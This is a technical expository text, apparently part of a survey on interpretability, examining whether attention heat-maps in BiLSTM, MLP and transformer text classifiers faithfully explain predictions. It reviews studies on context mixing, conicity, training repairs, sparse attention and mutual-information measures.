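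## Why does mixing context weaken the explanation, and can training repair it?

An encoder that mixes context can make an attention heat-map unreliable as an explanation in two ways. It may put information about one word into the hidden state of another, so we can no longer attribute a weight only to the word at its position. It may also make the hidden states so alike that the prediction hardly depends on how the model weights them.

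Whether each weight belongs to its own word is separate from whether the weights affect the prediction. If an encoder moved every word's information one place to the right, the state at "film" in "a dull film" would hold what a non-contextual encoder stores at "dull". The states would differ and the weights would matter as much as before, but the heat-map would highlight "film" instead of "dull". With a non-contextual encoder and the review "dreary, dismal, dire", each weight belongs to its own word, but all three states favour the negative label about equally, so almost any weights give the same prediction.

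An LSTM can cause both problems at once by copying the same summary of the text into every hidden state, which makes the states less specific to their words and more alike. The distinction still matters for the proposed repairs, because training that makes the hidden states differ doesn't necessarily keep each word's information in that word's hidden state.

### Information from other words

Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, measured how loosely words and hidden states correspond. They trained BiLSTM classifiers on three of Jain and Wallace's datasets and computed importance scores for the words and for the hidden states at the same positions. The table gives the mean Kendall correlation of each set of scores with the attention weights.

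| Dataset | Gradient, words | Gradient, hidden states | Leave-one-out, words | Leave-one-out, hidden states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.24 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| SST | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.49 |

The high figures for hidden states are partly a matter of arithmetic, like those for words in a non-contextual model. When a model classifies a single text, the gradient of the classifier's score z = θ · c with respect to a hidden state is

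∂z/∂hₜ = αₜ [θ + (θ · hₜ − z) ∂eₜ/∂hₜ]

This test also compares the attention weight with a measure that includes the weight as a factor. But the contrast between words and states still shows that the problem lies between a word and its hidden state. A large weight usually means that the classifier is sensitive to the hidden state at that position, but it is a much poorer guide to how sensitive the classifier is to the word there.

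Meister and colleagues also estimated how many words feed into each state. They measured how strongly each word affects the length of the state's vector, then summarised the spread of these influences as an entropy. The entropy is scaled from 0, when a single word has all the influence, to 1, when every word has the same influence. Measuring the influence on each component of the vector instead gave nearly identical results. The average entropy was 0.71 on IMDB, 0.75 on 20 Newsgroups and 0.93 on SST. In a 179-word review, 0.71 is equivalent to about 40 words influencing the state equally and the rest not at all. In a 19-word SST sentence, 0.93 is equivalent to about 15.

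Meister and colleagues infer from their version of the adversarial experiments that training can change how this information is distributed among the hidden states. When they kept the parameters of a trained IMDB model and pushed its attention away from the original weights, accuracy fell from 90% to 76%. A new model, trained from the start to have attention that was just as different, stayed at 90%. The drop to 76% also shows that the hidden states of an ordinary BiLSTM are not interchangeable, at least on IMDB.

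### Weights that hardly matter

For a linear classifier, there is a simple limit on how much the attention weights can matter. Let rₜ = θ · hₜ be the classifier's reading of each hidden state, and let α and β be two sets of weights over the same states. The classifier's score changes by

z(α) − z(β) = Σₜ (αₜ − βₜ) rₜ

Both sets of weights sum to 1, so the weight that some positions gain is exactly the weight that others lose. The amount that moves is d, the total variation distance between the two sets. It has the greatest effect if all of it moves between the state with the lowest reading and the state with the highest. Therefore

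|z(α) − z(β)| ≤ d · (max r − min r)

In "a dull film", the weights were 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. Swapping those of "a" and "dull" gives a distance of about 0.58. The table shows the effect of the swap with the original readings and with a second set, like those an encoder might produce if it spread the negative verdict over all three positions.

| Readings of "a", "dull", "film" | Gap | Limit on the change in score | Actual change | Probability of "positive" |
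| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1, −3.0, 0.2 | 3.2 | 1.84 | 1.78 | 0.13 → 0.46 |
| −1.9, −2.0, −1.95 | 0.1 | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.121 → 0.128 |

Before the swap, the two models have the same heat-map and almost the same prediction, but only the first model's prediction depends much on the weights.

The score is a weighted average of the readings, so it always lies between the lowest and the highest. In the second model, no attention weights could move the probability outside 0.119 to 0.130. If every reading in a text lies on the same side of zero, no attention weights can change the label. One can check this by computing the readings, without an adversarial search.

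*Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020) computes the probability that a BiLSTM model would give if all the attention were on a single hidden state. In one SST sentence, nearly every word, including neutral ones, produced about the same probability as the full prediction. For models with additive attention, the probability averaged over words was 0.71 on SST and 0.89 on AG News. Randomly shuffling the attention weights lowered F1 by only 5.0 points on SST and 3.9 on AG News.

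Adding LSTM layers, which gives the encoder more opportunity to mix context, made the attention weights matter even less. With one, two and three layers, shuffling the weights lowered F1 by 13.4, 3.8 and 1.4 points on IMDB, and by 3.9, 0.3 and 0.1 on AG News. Tutek and Šnajder call these experiments preliminary, but the experiments change the encoder's depth while keeping its type the same, whereas comparisons between an MLP and a BiLSTM change the type.

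Sun and Lu (2020) draw a related distinction, between a word's attention score and its polarity score, in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*. They analyse how attention develops during training, and discuss how the two scores interact to affect the model's performance and when attention becomes more or less interpretable.

### Hidden states that point the same way

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, explain the weakness of attention by the geometry of the hidden states. They measure conicity, the average cosine similarity between the hidden states and their mean h̄:

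conicity = (1/n) Σₜ cos(hₜ, h̄)

Here n is the number of hidden states. A value near 1 means the vectors lie in a narrow cone. The context vector is a weighted average of the hidden states, so it must lie in the same cone. Mohankumar and colleagues conclude that when the cone is narrow, very different weights can produce similar context vectors and predictions.

They trained LSTMs that read in one direction on classification, inference, paraphrase detection and question answering. The average conicity ranged from 0.43 on the third bAbI task to 0.77 on 20 Newsgroups and the tweets about side effects. Vectors with random directions would have had values between 0.02 and 0.30, depending on the dataset, so the LSTMs' hidden states tend to point the same way.

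However, conicity ignores the length of the vectors. For example, the hidden states (1, 0) and (5, 0) have the same direction, so their conicity is 1, the highest possible value. But with a classifier θ = (−1, 0), their readings are −1 and −5, and moving all the attention from the first to the second changes the probability from 0.27 to 0.007.

Conicity also does not depend on the direction the classifier reads. With the same θ, the states (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a conicity of only 0.32, but both have a reading of −1, so the attention weights don't affect the output. Adding the same large vector to every hidden state brings their conicity close to 1 but doesn't change the gap between their readings.

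The results for different datasets suggest that this matters in practice. Conicity was higher on 20 Newsgroups (0.77) than on SST (0.68), so shuffling should have had less effect on 20 Newsgroups. But in Tutek and Šnajder's models, shuffling lowered F1 by 14.1 points on 20 Newsgroups and by 5.0 on SST. The comparison is rough, because their encoders read in both directions and their 20 Newsgroups texts are about ten times as long. The gap between the readings is a more direct measure than conicity of how much the weights can matter, and it is just as easy to compute.

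### Forcing the hidden states apart

Mohankumar and colleagues changed the LSTM in two ways to make its hidden states less alike. Their orthogonal LSTM first computes an ordinary hidden state ĥₜ and then removes the part that points in the direction of the earlier states:

hₜ = ĥₜ − (ĥₜ · sₜ / sₜ · sₜ) sₜ, where sₜ = h₁ + … + hₜ₋₁

Each new state is therefore at right angles to the average of those before it. Their diversity LSTM keeps the usual equations but adds a penalty to the training objective:

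loss = −log p(correct label) + λ · conicity

The weight of diversity relative to accuracy, λ, was 0.5 for most datasets. Conicity fell to between 0.04 and 0.24 with the diversity LSTM and to between 0.07 and 0.33 with the orthogonal LSTM. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, on half of the datasets.

| Dataset | Ordinary LSTM | Diversity LSTM | Orthogonal LSTM | Non-contextual encoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
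| SST | 81.8 | 80.0 | 80.1 | 80.1 |
| IMDB | 89.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 | 88.3 |
| Yelp | 95.6 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 92.9 |
| Diabetes | 92.3 | 92.0 | 87.1 | 85.4 |
| SNLI | 78.2 | 77.0 | 76.5 | 75.4 |
| bAbI, task 2 | 40.1 | 40.2 | 56.1 | 33.2 |
| CNN | 63.1 | 58.2 | 54.3 | 37.4 |

In classification, modifying the LSTM usually lowers accuracy by a point or two, but that can be most of the accuracy gained from context. On SST, neither modified LSTM does better than the non-contextual encoder, and on IMDB both stay within half a point of it. Anyone who wants a readable heat-map for these two tasks could leave out the LSTM. The modified LSTMs are more useful for question answering, where the non-contextual encoder fails, though their accuracy on the CNN dataset still drops by 5 to 9 points.

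Randomly shuffling the attention weights changed the modified models' output considerably, while the ordinary LSTM's output changed little on several datasets. The training itself would lead one to expect roughly this result, because moving weight between more varied hidden states usually changes the output more, whether or not the weights were on the right words to begin with.

Mohankumar and colleagues also repeated Serrano and Smith's test of removing hidden states in order of attention. The ordinary LSTM's label often didn't change until a large fraction of the states had been removed, while the modified models' labels changed much sooner. But when judging paraphrases, the modified models still changed their labels late, perhaps because they need the whole sentence. In question answering, even the ordinary LSTM changed its answer quickly, because it attends to the answer word and can't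 give the answer once that word's state is gone.

Neither test can detect information that has moved to another position. The imaginary encoder that shifts every word one place to the right would pass both, because its hidden states are varied and its weights identify the important states. The orthogonal LSTM adds another dependence on context, since it computes each state partly from the sum of all earlier states.

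Two other experiments compare attention weights with words. In one, Mohankumar and colleagues trained a separate network to select as few words as possible from each text while preserving the classifier's prediction. On IMDB, the selected words received 47% of the ordinary LSTM's attention and 76% of the diversity LSTM's, even though the selection shrank from 22% to 17% of the text. On Amazon reviews, the share of attention rose from 35% to 40%, but the selection grew from 16% to 24% of the text, so attention per selected word fell. It also fell slightly on the anaemia summaries, but rose on the other six classification datasets.

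The other experiment measured the Pearson correlation between attention and the gradient importance of each word. The correlation was higher for the diversity LSTM on every dataset except SNLI, where it fell from 0.58 to 0.51. On the second bAbI task it rose from 0.16 to 0.70. Diversity training therefore seems to help with displaced information too, although it does not target that problem directly. A plausible reason is that an LSTM can most easily make one hidden state different from the next by using the current word.

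### Keeping each word in its own hidden state

Tutek and Šnajder dealt with displaced information more directly. A classifier has to produce only a label, so nothing in its training rewards an encoder for preserving the word at each position. They tried several ways of adding such a reward or preserving the word outright:

- **Concatenation** attaches the word's embedding eₜ to the BiLSTM's output, so the hidden state contains both.
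- **A residual connection** adds the embedding to the output, component by component.
- **Tying** adds a penalty to the training loss, proportional to the average of ‖hₜ − eₜ‖², so that hidden states stay close to their embeddings.
- **Masked-word prediction** hides 15% of the words and trains the model to guess them from the hidden states, alongside the classification task.

The table shows F1 with the learned weights, followed by the number of points lost after a random shuffle. The models use additive attention.

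| Dataset | Unmodified | Concatenation | Tying | Masked words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST | 84.2 (−5.0) | 83.7 (−4.7) | 83.5 (−18.0) | 82.8 (−15.6) |
| AG News | 95.9 (−3.9) | 95.9 (−2.6) | 95.0 (−14.6) | 95.2 (−6.6) |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 (−14.1) | 91.3 (−28.2) | 91.4 (−43.2) | 91.5 (−66.0) |
| IMDB | 88.3 (−13.4) | 88.3 (−14.0) | 87.1 (−43.3) | 87.5 (−26.5) |
| Anaemia | 92.4 (−22.4) | 92.8 (−22.2) | 91.3 (−27.6) | 89.7 (−37.7) |

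Tying and masked-word prediction make the models depend much more on their attention weights, and usually lower F1 by less than two points. Concatenation makes a clear difference only on 20 Newsgroups. Tutek and Šnajder report that the residual connection performs similarly.

Tutek and Šnajder measured how well a hidden state identifies its word. They grouped embeddings and hidden states into clusters and estimated the mutual information between the two, which is higher the better one predicts the other. For the most frequent words in SST, it was 2.3 in the unmodified model, 5.1 with the residual connection, 4.9 with tying and 3.7 with masked words. By this measure, the residual connection preserved the word best, but it had little effect on the shuffling test.

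Mutual information shows whether the word is still in its hidden state, but not what else is there or which part the classifier uses. With concatenation or a residual connection, the classifier can still use the BiLSTM's summary of the text and ignore the embedding. Tying penalises anything in the hidden state that is not in the embedding, so the hidden state can hold less of that summary. The results suggest that preserving the word is not enough, and that the repair works mainly by limiting the context in a hidden state.

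On AG News, the average probability from a single hidden state fell from 0.89 to 0.62 with tying and to 0.70 with masked words. In the SST sentence, tying moved the probabilities for neutral words close to 0.5, leaving only a few words that could have produced the prediction on their own.

Tutek and Šnajder consider it a strength if altering a model's attention weights breaks its predictions, because fewer alternative heat-maps then fit the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter, by contrast, don't regard robustness to such changes as a fault. A heat-map can show what a prediction depended on only if the prediction is sensitive to the weights. That sensitivity isn't sufficient, though, because a model can depend heavily on weights assigned to hidden states that carry information from other words.

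Tutek and Šnajder also trained whole adversarial models, as Wiegreffe and Pinter had done. The more an adversarial model's attention differed from the original's, the more its predictions changed, and this effect was stronger with masked-word training. They conclude little from this, because an adversary that must reproduce even the original model's mistakes will probably pick up similar patterns in the data, and a very different set of weights might be either misleading or an equally good alternative. They suggest using texts in which people have marked the relevant words. This would help distinguish misleading weights from good alternatives, but by Jacovi and Goldberg's rules it would test whether the heat-map is plausible, not whether it is faithful.

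### A separate score for every word

The repairs so far apply only to recurrent encoders. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* proposes one that works with any encoder, called Task-Scaling. It multiplies each weighted hidden state by a further number that depends only on the word:

c = Σₜ αₜ s(xₜ) hₜ

Here xₜ is the word at position t, and s(xₜ) is the same wherever that word occurs. In the simplest version, the model learns one number for each word in its vocabulary, multiplies the word's embedding by it and sums the components. Other versions learn a separate number for each component of the embedding or apply a small convolution to it. Chrysostomou and Aletras took the idea from bag-of-words models, which give each word the same weight in every context and are easy to interpret.

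The table compares models with and without the simplest version. The first two columns of figures give the percentage of decisions flipped by removing the top-ranked word, and the last two give the average share of words that must be removed to flip a decision.

| Encoder | Top word, attention | Top word, attention × gradient | Share removed, attention | Share removed, attention × gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
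| MLP | 8.0 → 6.0 | 13.7 → 14.6 | 0.41 → 0.43 | 0.17 → 0.15 |
| CNN | 9.3 → 6.2 | 13.9 → 14.7 | 0.45 → 0.47 | 0.27 → 0.16 |
| LSTM | 6.2 → 4.8 | 8.3 → 12.8 | 0.56 → 0.48 | 0.44 → 0.20 |
| GRU | 6.2 → 5.7 | 8.3 → 14.2 | 0.57 → 0.45 | 0.43 → 0.16 |
| BERT | 4.8 → 6.2 | 5.7 → 8.0 | 0.59 → 0.46 | 0.52 → 0.29 |

Attention multiplied by its gradient improves in every row. Attention alone becomes worse at finding the single most important word with every encoder except BERT, and its results for the share of words are mixed.

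The difference arises because a word's contribution to the classifier's score is now αₜ · s(xₜ) · (θ · hₜ), and a heat map of attention shows only the first factor. Task-Scaling has moved part of the word's importance into s(xₜ), which can also be negative. The gradient with respect to αₜ contains the other two factors, so multiplying it by the attention weight recovers the whole contribution. The method may therefore make the model easier to explain, but not by making its attention weights more informative.

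Task-Scaling also seems to change the model itself. Chrysostomou and Aletras applied three methods that do not use attention (word omission, the gradient multiplied by the input, and Integrated Gradients) to the same models. In most cases, these methods also required fewer removals with Task-Scaling. For the LSTM with additive attention on the tweets about side effects, the share of words removed using Integrated Gradients fell from 0.80 to 0.34. If very different explanation methods all improve together, the most likely cause is that the new model's decisions depend on fewer words or are easier to overturn.

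This affects one of the paper's main comparisons, between attention times gradient in the scaled models and the other methods in the unscaled ones. For the LSTM on the tweets, attention times gradient scores 0.32 in the scaled model, while Integrated Gradients scores 0.80 in the unscaled one. But Integrated Gradients scores 0.34 in the scaled model, so nearly all of the advantage came from changing the model. Accuracy fell only slightly overall, and F1 rose from 0.68 to 0.74 for the MLP with additive attention on the tweets.

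### Fewer connections

Another popular idea is to make attention sparse, so that most weights are exactly zero and a reader has only a few words to consider. Meister and colleagues tested this by replacing the softmax with sparsemax, which also turns scores into weights that sum to 1 but gives low scores a weight of zero. In their BiLSTMs, the correlation between attention and the gradient importance of hidden states rose to about 0.98. That is nearly automatic, since a state with zero weight also has zero gradient. The correlation with the importance of words fell from 0.36 to 0.31 on IMDB, barely changed on 20 Newsgroups and rose from 0.25 to 0.45 on SST.

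On IMDB, it fell further as they made attention sparser. They suspect that the encoder responds to sparsity by moving information between the hidden states. In support of this, they conclude that word importance becomes more spread out as attention becomes sparser, but the negative correlations they report imply the opposite if, as they state, larger values of their parameter mean more sparsity. It is safer to conclude that sparse attention identifies a few hidden states but not which words those states describe.

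In a BiLSTM, sparse attention does nothing to stop the recurrent encoder from mixing words. In a transformer, attention is itself what carries information from one position to another, so making it sparse limits the mixing. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, tried this on two language models, GPT-2 and OLMo-7B, which has seven billion parameters. They gave every connection between two positions a gate that is either open or shut, and continued training with the aim of

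minimising the expected number of open gates, subject to prediction loss ≤ τ

The limit τ was close to the original model's loss (3.50 against 3.48 for GPT-2, and 2.29 against 2.25 for OLMo). Only 0.22% of the connections in GPT-2 and 0.44% in OLMo remained active.

Draye and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of attention heads (a head is one of a transformer's sets of attention weights) that accounts for 90% of a model's preference for the right answer. When the task was to continue a repeated string of letters, the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads and the sparse version needed 9. Across several tasks, the sparse models needed 5 to 97 times fewer connections. This makes the computation much easier to trace, but Draye and colleagues warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations of a model's behaviour. Their experiment also measured how many parts one must examine,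 whereas the BiLSTM tests measured whether large weights fall on the important words.

### Explaining the original model or replacing it

All of these methods change the model. Some train a new model from scratch, while the method for sparse transformers continues training an existing one. The resulting heat-maps describe the changed model, and applying them to the original model requires further argument.

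Similar accuracy is not enough for that argument. Two models that each label 90% of reviews correctly can disagree on up to 20% of them if they make their mistakes on different reviews. Even models with identical predictions may reach them in different ways, and assuming otherwise already caused trouble for Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial models. The difference is obvious on the second bAbI task, where the orthogonal LSTM answered 56.1% of the questions correctly and the ordinary LSTM 40.1%. The orthogonal LSTM's attention can therefore hardly explain how the ordinary LSTM arrived at its answers.

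Draye and colleagues come closer to preserving the original model. They start from its parameters, and during training they also penalise differences between its predictions and the sparse version's. Yet they describe the result as a model that has reorganised its connections, which fits the drop from 61 heads to 9. They take the sparse models' success as a sign that much of the attention in ordinary transformers is redundant. Redundant heads may still take part in the original model's computation, and a faithful explanation of that model would have to include them.

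The risk is greater when training pushes attention towards an outside standard of importance. Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022), in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, describe a later method by Chrysostomou and Aletras that does this for transformers. It scores the words of a text with TextRank, which is independent of the classifier, and penalises the model when its attention departs from those scores. Saha and colleagues report that faithfulness improved on five datasets. But the training objective directly rewards agreement with TextRank, so a heat-map that agrees with TextRank is not evidence that the prediction depends on the highlighted words. Showing that dependence requires a test on the trained model, such as deleting those words.

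These objections don't apply if a hospital uses the modified model to make its predictions. The heat-map then comes from the model in use, and the hospital can weigh any loss of accuracy against a better explanation. If it keeps the original model and uses the modified one only for heat-maps, it needs evidence that the two respond alike. It could test this by deleting the same words from the same texts and checking whether both models' predictions change by similar amounts.

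## Why did one study find the recurrent encoder best?

Wen and colleagues compared an MLP, a convolutional network (CNN) and a BiLSTM, and found that attention did best with the BiLSTM and worst with the MLP. This seems to contradict other studies, which had found higher correlations with non-contextual encoders. Wen and colleagues used nearly the same datasets as Jain and Wallace and built on their code, so the disagreement most likely comes from the measure. They tested whether, over a whole test set, large weights fall on hidden states that carry information about the output, whereas the other studies measured which words or hidden states a single prediction depended on.

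### How much a hidden state reveals about the output

Their measure is mutual information. Magri, Whittingstall and colleagues (2009), in *A toolbox for the fast information analysis*, explain it for brain recordings as the reduction in uncertainty about a stimulus that one gains from observing a single response. Here the hidden state H takes the place of the response and the model's output Y the place of the stimulus:

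I(H; Y) = Σ p(h, y) log₂ [p(h, y) / (p(h) p(y))]

Suppose a model labels 50 reviews negative and 50 positive, and we sort the most-attended hidden state of each review into cluster A or cluster B. If all the negative reviews are in A and all the positive ones are in B, the cluster determines the label and the mutual information is 1 bit. If A holds 40 of the negative reviews and 10 of the positive ones, the mutual information is 0.28 bits. If A holds half of each, it is 0.

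Wen and colleagues apply this in five steps:

1. Rank the hidden states of each test text by attention weight.
2. Put the top-ranked state of every text in one group, the second-ranked states in another, and so on.
3. Sort the hidden states into 50 to 200 clusters with k-means, a method that puts nearby vectors together. For tasks with two classes, sort the outputs into five clusters as well. For the other tasks, use the predicted class.
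4. Estimate the mutual information between cluster and output for each group.
5. Compute the Kendall correlation between these estimates and the average attention weight at each rank, counting the ranks with more attention more heavily.

The average weight falls from one rank to the next by construction, so a correlation of 1 means only that the estimated information also falls at every step. The size of the drops doesn't matter, so three groups with 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88 bits would score the same as three groups with 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 bits.

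### Which combinations did well

Wen and colleagues tried "deep" attention, which computes the score with several network layers, as well as additive and scaled dot-product attention. They trained every combination ten times on eleven datasets. The table shows average correlations. The two MLP figures follow from the other averages if each encoder counts equally.

| Encoder | Additive attention | Deep attention |
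| --- | --- | --- |
| BiLSTM | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| CNN | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| MLP | about 0.60 | about 0.59 |
| All three | 0.80 | 0.74 |

The BiLSTM is ahead only with additive attention, and only slightly. The MLP is far behind the other two encoders, partly because of the choice of tasks. Correlations dropped for every encoder in question answering and inference, but they dropped most for the MLP, which was also much less accurate at question answering. In the story where John and Sandra both travel to the garden, an MLP gives the two occurrences of "garden" identical hidden states. They must then get identical attention weights, so the model can't give more weight to the one in the sentence about Sandra.

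Scaled dot-product attention averaged only 0.45 over all encoders, possibly because of the query's starting values. Tutek and Šnajder found that their dot-product attention always ended up uniform when they used their software's default starting values for the query. Sampling those values from a standard normal distribution solved the problem. Wen and colleagues don't describe their starting values, but they report that models with low correlations tended to have more uniform weights. Dot-product attention also did worse than additive attention in Chrysostomou and Aletras's removal tests, so starting values may not be the only cause.

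Wen and colleagues conclude that nearly equal weights are uninformative. If ten words each have about a tenth of the attention, which one ranks first is nearly arbitrary. To test this, they replaced the softmax with a Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the scores and divides them by a "temperature", here 0.8. The division alone would raise the weight of "dull" in "a dull film" from 0.67 to 0.73. The correlation rose or stayed the same in 85 of 99 models, including 59 of the 63 classification models but only 26 of the 36 for question answering and inference. The gain applies only to hidden states. Meister and colleagues found in their sparsemax experiments that sharper attention did not reliably agree better with the importance of words.

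### Does attention find the information, or does the encoder supply it?

A high correlation could arise because the attention mechanism learns to find informative hidden states, or because the encoder learns to put information where the attention already is. Wen and colleagues ran two ablations (experiments that disable one part of a model) on the BiLSTM with additive attention.

In one experiment, the researchers kept the hidden states fixed and trained a new attention mechanism on them. The correlation did not fall on any dataset and rose by up to 0.07. This is good evidence that the mechanism can find informative states by itself.

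In the other, they kept the attention weights fixed and trained the encoder and classifier from scratch. The correlation fell by 0.07 on SNLI, 0.16 on IMDB, 0.71 on SST and 1.70 on the first bAbI task. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the fall of 1.70 left it at −0.70 or below, so the groups with the highest weights had become the least informative. Wen and colleagues infer that the BiLSTM does not move information to the positions with high weights.

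That inference depends on which weights they fixed, which the paper leaves unclear. It refers to fixing the scores, but also to attention values "forced to a constant". If every hidden state had the same weight, there would be no ranking to test, and the result would depend on how the software ordered the ties. We would then learn little from the experiment about how a BiLSTM behaves when some positions have more weight than others.

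### Very different attention, nearly the same score

The adversarial models suggest that a BiLSTM can move information. Wen and colleagues trained them with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method, in which a second model imitates the first one's predictions while using different attention weights. They could not produce suitable adversarial models for question answering or inference, so the table covers only classification.

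| Dataset | Mean change in output | Divergence of attention weights | Fall in correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AG News | 0.009 | 0.664 | 0.05 |
| IMDB | 0.021 | 0.482 | 0.08 |
| Diabetes | 0.021 | 0.464 | 0.05 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.037 | 0.391 | 0.09 |
| Anaemia | 0.020 | 0.384 | 0.02 |
| SST | 0.036 | 0.316 | 0.04 |
| Tweets on side effects | 0.001 | 0.194 | 0.02 |

Repeated runs of the ordinary model differed by up to 0.05, so five of the seven drops are within normal variation. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that attention is robust, since the weights still track the informative hidden states after adversarial training.

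The same result is a problem for someone reading a heat-map, because they can't use the score to determine which words matter. On AG News the divergence is close to its maximum of 0.69, so the two models put their attention on almost entirely different positions. Their heat-maps would highlight different words for the same prediction, yet both models would get nearly the same high score.

Both scores can be correct if each model's encoder has put the information in the positions that model attends to. This fits the adversarial experiments of Meister and colleagues. Moving a trained model's attention lowered its accuracy on all three datasets, but new models trained to have attention that differed just as much from the original stayed accurate.

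Part of the correlation also follows from how the model computes its output. If one hidden state has a weight of 0.9, the context vector is nearly a copy of that state, so the output depends almost entirely on it. That state will almost inevitably be informative about the output, wherever it is in the text. This is true of both adversarial and ordinary models. It would also explain why the correlation is low when the weights are nearly equal.

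### How reliable are the estimates?

Uncorrected estimates of mutual information are too high on average, as Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026) show in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*. The error grows with the number of clusters and shrinks with more examples or more true information. Wen and colleagues describe no correction. In a simulation by Magri and colleagues, the uncorrected estimate needed about 100 times as many examples per stimulus as there were possible responses. With 50 clusters of hidden states, that would mean about 5,000 texts for each output group. The 20 Newsgroups test set has 334 texts in total, and SNLI, the largest, has about 3,300 per class.

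For a sense of scale, the usual first-order approximation to the error is

(clusters − 1)(output groups − 1) / (2n ln 2) bits

where n is the number of texts. For 20 Newsgroups with 50 clusters and five output groups, this is about 0.4 bits, even if the hidden states reveal nothing about the output. The most that five equally common output groups allow is 2.3 bits.

The correlation uses only the order of the values, so an error of this size is less serious than it would be if their absolute size mattered. Every rank contributes about the same number of hidden states, so most of the error should cancel out, provided that the number of clusters is also the same. The remaining error makes it harder to order ranks with similar information. An average correlation of 0.92 over eleven datasets is unlikely to be due to noise.

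The comparison between encoders is less reliable, because the estimate also depends on how the vectors are arranged in space. In *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, Geiger (2020) reviews many such estimates and concludes that the choice of bins strongly affects the results. If the bins are too large, most of the data falls into one bin and the estimate is close to zero. If they are too small, nearly every example gets its own bin and the hidden states seem to determine the class completely. Wen and colleagues avoid the second problem by requiring at least two hidden states in each cluster.

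The method may favour the recurrent encoder because k-means groups vectors by distance, without regard to the output. An MLP's hidden states differ from word to word, and SST has a vocabulary of about 16,000 words. With 50 to 200 clusters, some positive and negative words may share a cluster, and the estimate would then miss information that the classifier can use. Each of a BiLSTM's hidden states can summarise the whole text, so they are more likely to fall into clusters that match the label.

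The rankings are also short. Wen and colleagues cut them off at a point that depends on text length and on where the weights become negligible. Texts in the first bAbI task average eight words, so their rankings can't have many ranks. Five ranks give only ten pairs to compare, and one pair in the wrong order lowers an ordinary Kendall correlation from 1 to 0.8.

The weighting makes the top ranks count even more. Suppose three ranks have average weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and each pair counts in proportion to the product of its two weights. If the first group is the most informative but the other two are in the wrong order, the weighted correlation is 0.82, while the ordinary one is 0.33. The weighting is appropriate because readers look at the darkest words first, and it avoids the noise from unimportant words that affected Jain and Wallace's correlations. But it also means that a high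 correlation mostly reflects the one or two hidden states with the most attention.

### Information is different from influence

Serrano and Smith also tested hidden states, and they concluded that attention weights are "only noisy predictors of even intermediate components' importance", so the difference between hidden states and words doesn't explain the whole conflict. In their tests, the recurrent models' decisions took longest to flip.

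The two studies can both be right because a recurrent encoder copies information between positions, which can make each hidden state more informative about the output but less necessary for producing it. The encoder in the earlier example spreads the negative verdict of "a dull film" over all three positions. If it does the same for every review, any single hidden state is enough to predict the label, so the mutual information is high. Yet removing the state with the most attention barely changes the score, because the other two contain the same evidence.

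A hidden state could also affect every prediction and still have zero mutual information with the output. This would happen if it lowered the score by the same amount in every text, because it would then never vary.

Wen and colleagues' correlation also averages over a test set. The top-ranked hidden states may be the most informative group overall while the third-ranked state determines the prediction for one review, and the correlation would not reveal this. A person who wants to know why the model rejected one loan application or flagged one patient needs an answer for that case.

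### From the hidden state back to the word

The difference between hidden states and words still explains part of the conflict. In Meister and colleagues' BiLSTMs, attention agreed much less closely with the importance of words than with the importance of the hidden states at the same positions, even after allowing for the fact that some of the agreement with hidden states is built in.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge this gap, writing that their analysis connects the output only to what enters the attention layer, and that a full explanation would also have to connect it to the model's input. Tutek and Šnajder's estimates of the mutual information between words and hidden states, based on 1,000 clusters and up to a million vectors, describe that missing link. For frequent words in 20 Newsgroups, the mutual information was 1.6 in an ordinary BiLSTM with additive attention and 4.3 with the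 residual connection, a value they consider close to the best realistically achievable. On AG News the figures were 1.9 and 5.5. The design that does best on Wen and colleagues' measure thus has hidden states that retain rather little about their own words.

When Wiegreffe and Pinter used a BiLSTM's weights to guide a word-by-word model, the test did distinguish ordinary from adversarial attention, most clearly on SST and IMDB. The comparison with Wen and colleagues is rough, because Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the adversaries in this test with a stronger push away from the original weights.

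A closer comparison would repeat Wen and colleagues' procedure but collect the word at each attention rank, rather than the hidden state, and estimate how much information it gives about the output. If the adversarial AG News model attends to uninformative words, its correlation should then fall by much more than 0.05. Even a high correlation, though, would describe the test set as a whole and not any single prediction.

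## What do raw attention weights leave out in a transformer?

Most of the models described so far have one attention layer on top of a separate encoder. A transformer stacks attention layers, and each layer acts as the encoder for the next because it mixes the hidden states that the next layer weights. Information is therefore displaced at every layer, as it is in a BiLSTM. The weights also leave out other parts of the calculation, and since 2019 researchers have proposed corrections for most of these omissions.

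### Many heads, many layers

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts with one vector for each. Every layer has several attention heads that work side by side. At each position, a head multiplies the hidden state by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. The score that position i gives to position j is qᵢ · kⱼ / √m, as in any scaled dot-product attention, and a softmax turns the scores into weights αᵢⱼ. The head's output at position i is

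oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

This is self-attention, since the queries, keys and values all come from the same text. Each head has one set of weights for every position, whereas the earlier classifiers had one set per text. BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so for a text of 128 tokens it computes 144 × 128 × 128 weights, or about 2.4 million.

At each position, the layer adds the heads' outputs to the existing hidden state (the residual connection). A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately, and the result goes to the next layer.

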